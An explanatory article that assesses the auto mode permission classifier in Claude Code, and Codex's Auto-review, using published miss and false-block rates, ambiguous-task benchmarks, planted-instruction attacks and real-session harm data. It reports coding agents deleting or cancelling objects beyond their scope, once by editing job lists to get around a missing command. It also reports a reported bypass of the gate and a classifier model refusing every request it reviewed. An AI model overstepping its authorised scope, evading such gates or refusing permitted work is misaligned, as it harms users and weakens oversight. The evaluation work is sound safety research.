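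The same comparison works for live agents if the tester can build realistic sessions. The UK AI Security Institute based its test tasks on summaries of real coding work, and the models it tested could not reliably tell the resulting sessions from real use. Telling an agent that it is or isn't in a test may be a weaker check. In Donnelly's experiment, a statement that the session was a test raised the rate of "§" signs from 5.0% to 94.3% on one set of harmful requests. On a set of agent tasks involving blackmail and similar misconduct, the rate rose only from 0.2% to 0.4%. Either the statement did not convince the model there, or the sign was a poor measure of awareness in long tasks. So if an agent behaves the same after such a statement, the tester can't conclude that awareness has no effect.

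## One permission gate measured before and after release

When Anthropic introduced auto mode in Claude Code in March 2026, it published error rates on real actions and synthetic cases. In August it added an experiment with paid testers, two outside tests with simulated attacks, and data from real sessions. Independent researchers tested auto mode in April and again in November. These results show how well early measurements of a permission gate predicted later ones, although both the gate and the agent changed in the meantime.

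Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) dates the first, limited release to 24 March and general availability to 10 July. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

### Rules and a two-stage classifier

Auto mode immediately runs read-only tools and anything the user's own narrow rules allow. It also immediately runs edits to files inside the project folder, because users can review them through version control. It sends shell commands, web requests and almost everything else to the reviewing model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. It suspends any user rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run, since such a rule would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

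The classifier has two stages. The first answers only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt. If it objects, the second stage examines the same material, reasons about it and makes the final decision. Anthropic reported these error rates in March:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly blocked, of 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed, of 52 real oversteps | 6.6% | 17% |
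| Missed, of 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage spares users about 810 wrong refusals in every 10,000 actions, but it lets through roughly another tenth of the oversteps.

### What the first error rates covered

The 10,000 actions came from Anthropic employees' everyday use of Claude Code, so the 0.4% rate is evidence that the gate rarely interrupts work like theirs.

The 52 oversteps also came from employees' sessions. In each case, the employee refused the action at the time or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out oversteps that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the gate's first stage on these cases and used them to compare inputs for the classifier. A gate tends to do better on cases used to tune it, so 17% may be too low for new oversteps, apart from the problem of the small sample.

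The synthetic leaks, many of them disguised, included web requests carrying private data, code sent to untrusted destinations and passwords embedded in web addresses. Results from testing on them support a claim about leaks of this type, but not about an agent that deletes the wrong branch.

Anthropic also looked at why the classifier missed oversteps. In most of the cases it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

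Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what auto mode replaces. Anthropic considers it a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise switch off all permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully.

### Deliberately ambiguous requests

If the classifier's main weakness is judging consent, it should do worst on vague requests. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring the Permission Gate* with AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests to delete old branches or stored files, cancel jobs, or restart services. Some requests named a single job, while others only mentioned that the stale jobs in a range of tickets "could use attention". For each request, the researchers decided in advance which objects the agent could change and placed similar objects beside them that it had to leave alone.

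Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the tasks in isolated containers with imitated tools. It attempted 253 changes, of which 142 were out of scope:

| | Out-of-scope actions missed | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| File edits that skipped the classifier | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |
| Actions the classifier judged | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |

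File edits account for less than half of the misses, and the miss rate without them was still 70.3%. The classifier blocked 29.7% of the out-of-scope actions it judged and 31.9% of the permitted ones, so it did no better than blocking 30% of actions at random.

The file edits were partly a product of the simulation. The test environment kept its lists of jobs and stored files inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job or deleting a stored file, it edited the list instead, and the simulator treated the entry as gone. On many real systems, editing such a list would not cancel anything. But some teams control live systems through files in a project, and they would have the same gap. The 81.0% applies to the whole harness in environments of that kind, while the 70.3% applies to the classifier.

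Ji and colleagues ran the same model without permission checks to measure the gate's effect on task completion. The model completed 29.7% of the tasks safely without the gate and 32.8% with it, a difference of four tasks out of 128. With one run per task, that difference could easily be due to chance.

### Paid testers and planted commands

The August results compared auto mode with people. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study in a prepared environment. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6%, refused it. Given the same 1,053 commands, auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

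A harness that required approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 of the commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The other 110 got past both.

The testers had no stake in the code, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often developers would notice a threat to their own database. The testers knew they were in a study, which may have made them more careful, but they didn't know it was about permission prompts. Real users approve 97% of prompts, which could be because they click through out of habit or because nearly all the prompts are harmless. Still, people protecting their own work would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match auto mode.

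The commands were also easy for the classifier to judge, because they were clearly dangerous and the study inserted them without regard to what the tester had asked for. The classifier therefore probably rarely had to decide whether a vague request authorized them, and most of its mistakes on real oversteps had come from that kind of decision.

The experiment supports the claim that auto mode recognises obvious danger more often than paid testers do after a series of routine prompts. It doesn't show that auto mode is better than careful review, and Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

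### Two tests with simulated attacks

Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

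Across the shared and unseen attacks combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. If the old version had missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the new one would miss about 7.8% of them (the 6% that both versions miss, plus 2% of the 88% that the old version caught). The improvement therefore extended beyond the attacks Anthropic had studied. The test can be used to compare the two versions of the gate, but not to estimate a miss rate for ordinary use.

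The 720 failed attempts to hijack agents with planted instructions are mainly evidence about the models, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded even without auto mode. If each of three models faced all 720 attempts, that rate corresponds to two successes in 2,160, so the gate could have prevented at most two. The same test was more informative about Codex's Auto-review, which reduced the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

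The outside company, Trajectory Labs, had optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. A real attacker could instead keep trying against the current model and gate. In late August, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) relayed a security researcher's report of an attack that got past auto mode.

Earlier that month, Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, had agreed that auto mode was better than constantly asking people for approval. But he pointed out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the result on planted instructions. He prefers to limit what data and tools an agent can reach, which reduces the harm from attacks the classifier misses.

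### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Level 7 meant damage to a production system, such as deleted rows in a live database. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode involved harm at level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested.

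This is the only published comparison of harm in real use, and Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity. But the percentages apply only to flagged sessions, and we don't know how often the monitoring flagged sessions in each mode. Suppose it flagged one in every 1,000 manual sessions and three in every 1,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then occur in 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, which would reverse the ranking. Anthropic also did not publish the number of sessions, so nobody outside the company can calculate a confidence interval.

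Users also chose their mode. Some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make auto mode look safer than it is. Others may have used auto mode for long unattended tasks, which would make it look less safe than it is because more can go wrong during those tasks.

Under manual approval, some commands can run without a person approving them. In June, about half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. Many of these rules were broad, covering, for example, every Python command. Auto mode suspends such broad rules, so part of its advantage may come from that rather than from the classifier's judgment, though users benefit either way.

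The results support the claim that serious unrequested harm was less common in flagged sessions with auto mode. They don't show that auto mode caused the difference, or how often harm occurs across all sessions.

Counts of refusals are weaker evidence. Anthropic reports that the classifier refused at least one action in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, and takes this as a sign that the classifier is useful. But at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one wrong refusal, so false positives alone could produce the same percentage.

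### The ambiguous tasks in November

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, as well as Alibaba's Qwen Code, on the AmPermBench tasks. Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%) and blocked 19 of 52 permitted ones (37%).

The study counted only actions that reached the classifier, so the right comparison is with April's 70.3%, not with 81.0%. The underlying rate may not have fallen. The classifier missed 13 of 24 actions, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of about 33% to 74%. When the researchers submitted the same 24 actions twice more, it missed 10 and then 16. The agent had also changed, and it proposed far fewer out-of-scope actions than in April.

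More importantly, the study found a reason for the misses. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions by the three products, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the tools had returned. For example, a user might ask for old files to be deleted without saying that this meant only their own files. The researchers therefore added a sentence to each request stating whose objects the agent could change, in which environment and for which part of the project. They then submitted the recorded actions again:

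| Product | Missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | Wrongly blocked, original request | Wrongly blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, so the classifiers had not simply become stricter. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

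By Anthropic's own policy, a gate fails if it allows an action the user hasn't authorised, even if nobody prohibited it. The classifier should treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user agrees, so a vague request should not be enough to delete a colleague's files. The same policy would also require the classifier to block many actions that AmPermBench counts as permitted. Some of the gate's "wrong" refusals may therefore reflect a difference between Anthropic's policy and the benchmark's rules on what a vague request allows.

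The limits came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct. Yang and colleagues did not test the partial or mistaken instructions that real users might write. The 8% for Claude Code also reflects only two misses in 24.

A more capable classifier model did not solve the problem. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the classifier, Claude Code missed only one of the 24 actions. But the model refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, the number wrongly blocked rose from 23 to 134. A test that measured only the miss rate would have shown a large improvement.

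Vague requests also lead agents to attempt more harmful actions. In the November runs, Claude Code proposed no out-of-scope actions when the request named its target, but it proposed them for about a third of the requests that covered a range of tickets. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar tendency on a larger set of tasks with approvals switched off. Across five combinations of agent and model, 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted crossed at least one boundary. Vague requests can therefore increase both the number of harmful attempts and the share of them that the gate misses.

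### Why the miss rates differ

The published miss rates for auto mode range from 5.7% to 81.0%. Leaving out the file edits that never reached the classifier, they are:

| Harmful actions | Missed | Claim the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks, March | 5.7% | The gate recognises most leaks of this type |
| Apollo's synthetic attacks, August | 7% | The changes helped against attacks of this type |
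| 1,053 planted commands, August | 11% | The gate notices obvious danger more often than the testers did |
| 52 oversteps from real sessions, March | 17% | The gate misses some of the oversteps that people notice |
| 24 actions on ambiguous tasks, November | 54% | The gate often allows actions beyond limits the user has not stated |
| 91 actions on ambiguous tasks, April | 70.3% | The same, for an earlier version |

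The command alone is enough for the classifier to detect a password being sent to an unknown website, but detecting that an agent is deleting the wrong person's files also requires information about what the user meant. The miss rate is higher in the tests where more depends on the user's intentions, although changes to the gate between March and November may explain some of the differences.

The rates can all be correct because they are averages over different actions. Suppose the gate misses 10% of clear oversteps and 70% of ambiguous ones. If six of the 52 real oversteps (about 12%) were ambiguous, it would miss 17% of the 52. Ji and colleagues also attribute the difference between their result and Anthropic's to the workload and do not regard it as a contradiction.

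Anthropic carried out or commissioned all of the August work and decided what to publish, which could have biased the results. The two attack tests limited this risk by using attacks it had never seen, but the analysis of real sessions had no such safeguard. The independent tests found much higher miss rates, but they used harder tasks, so the difference is not evidence that Anthropic's figures were biased.

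### Which early results anticipated later ones

Anthropic's explanation of the misses in March was a better guide to later results than its error rates were. Anthropic had found that the classifier usually detected the danger but misjudged consent, and in November, stating the limits of consent removed most of the misses.

Anthropic had also described a drawback of hiding tool outputs from the classifier. If the user never named a particular job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found it in a list or made it up. Yang and colleagues measured this effect in a separate comparison of several models, using a procedure based on Qwen Code's. With the limits stated, the models missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations without tool outputs and 4% with them. But hiding the outputs protects the classifier from instructions planted in them, and the November study did not test that protection.

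Anthropic also gave examples in March of actions that auto mode would block, such as deleting remote branches after a request to "clean up old branches" or guessing which job a user wants to cancel. But in the April test, the gate missed 17 of 22 out-of-scope actions in branch clean-up and 17 of 32 in job cancellation. The tasks were not identical to Anthropic's examples, but they were similar enough to show that a gate that blocks such an action once may not block it reliably.

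The November study repeated April's main result about the classifier, which again did not block out-of-scope actions significantly more often than permitted ones. The later study used a different agent and classifier model, and it assigned labels with fixed rules instead of a language model, as in April. The gap in coverage may also remain, since Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* still notes that some actions skip the classifier.

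Stating the limits can't help when a command has effects that aren't shown in the classifier's input. In a case from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asked an agent to run a deployment tool and auto mode allowed it, but the tool also overwrote the project's source code. The experiment used another company's model as the classifier, so it doesn't provide a miss rate for Anthropic's. But any model given only the command would lack the same information.

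The problem extends beyond Anthropic to OpenAI's Codex. Its Auto-review refused 90.3% of OpenAI's synthetic cases of overstepping, but in November it approved 78 of 84 out-of-scope actions on the ambiguous tasks.
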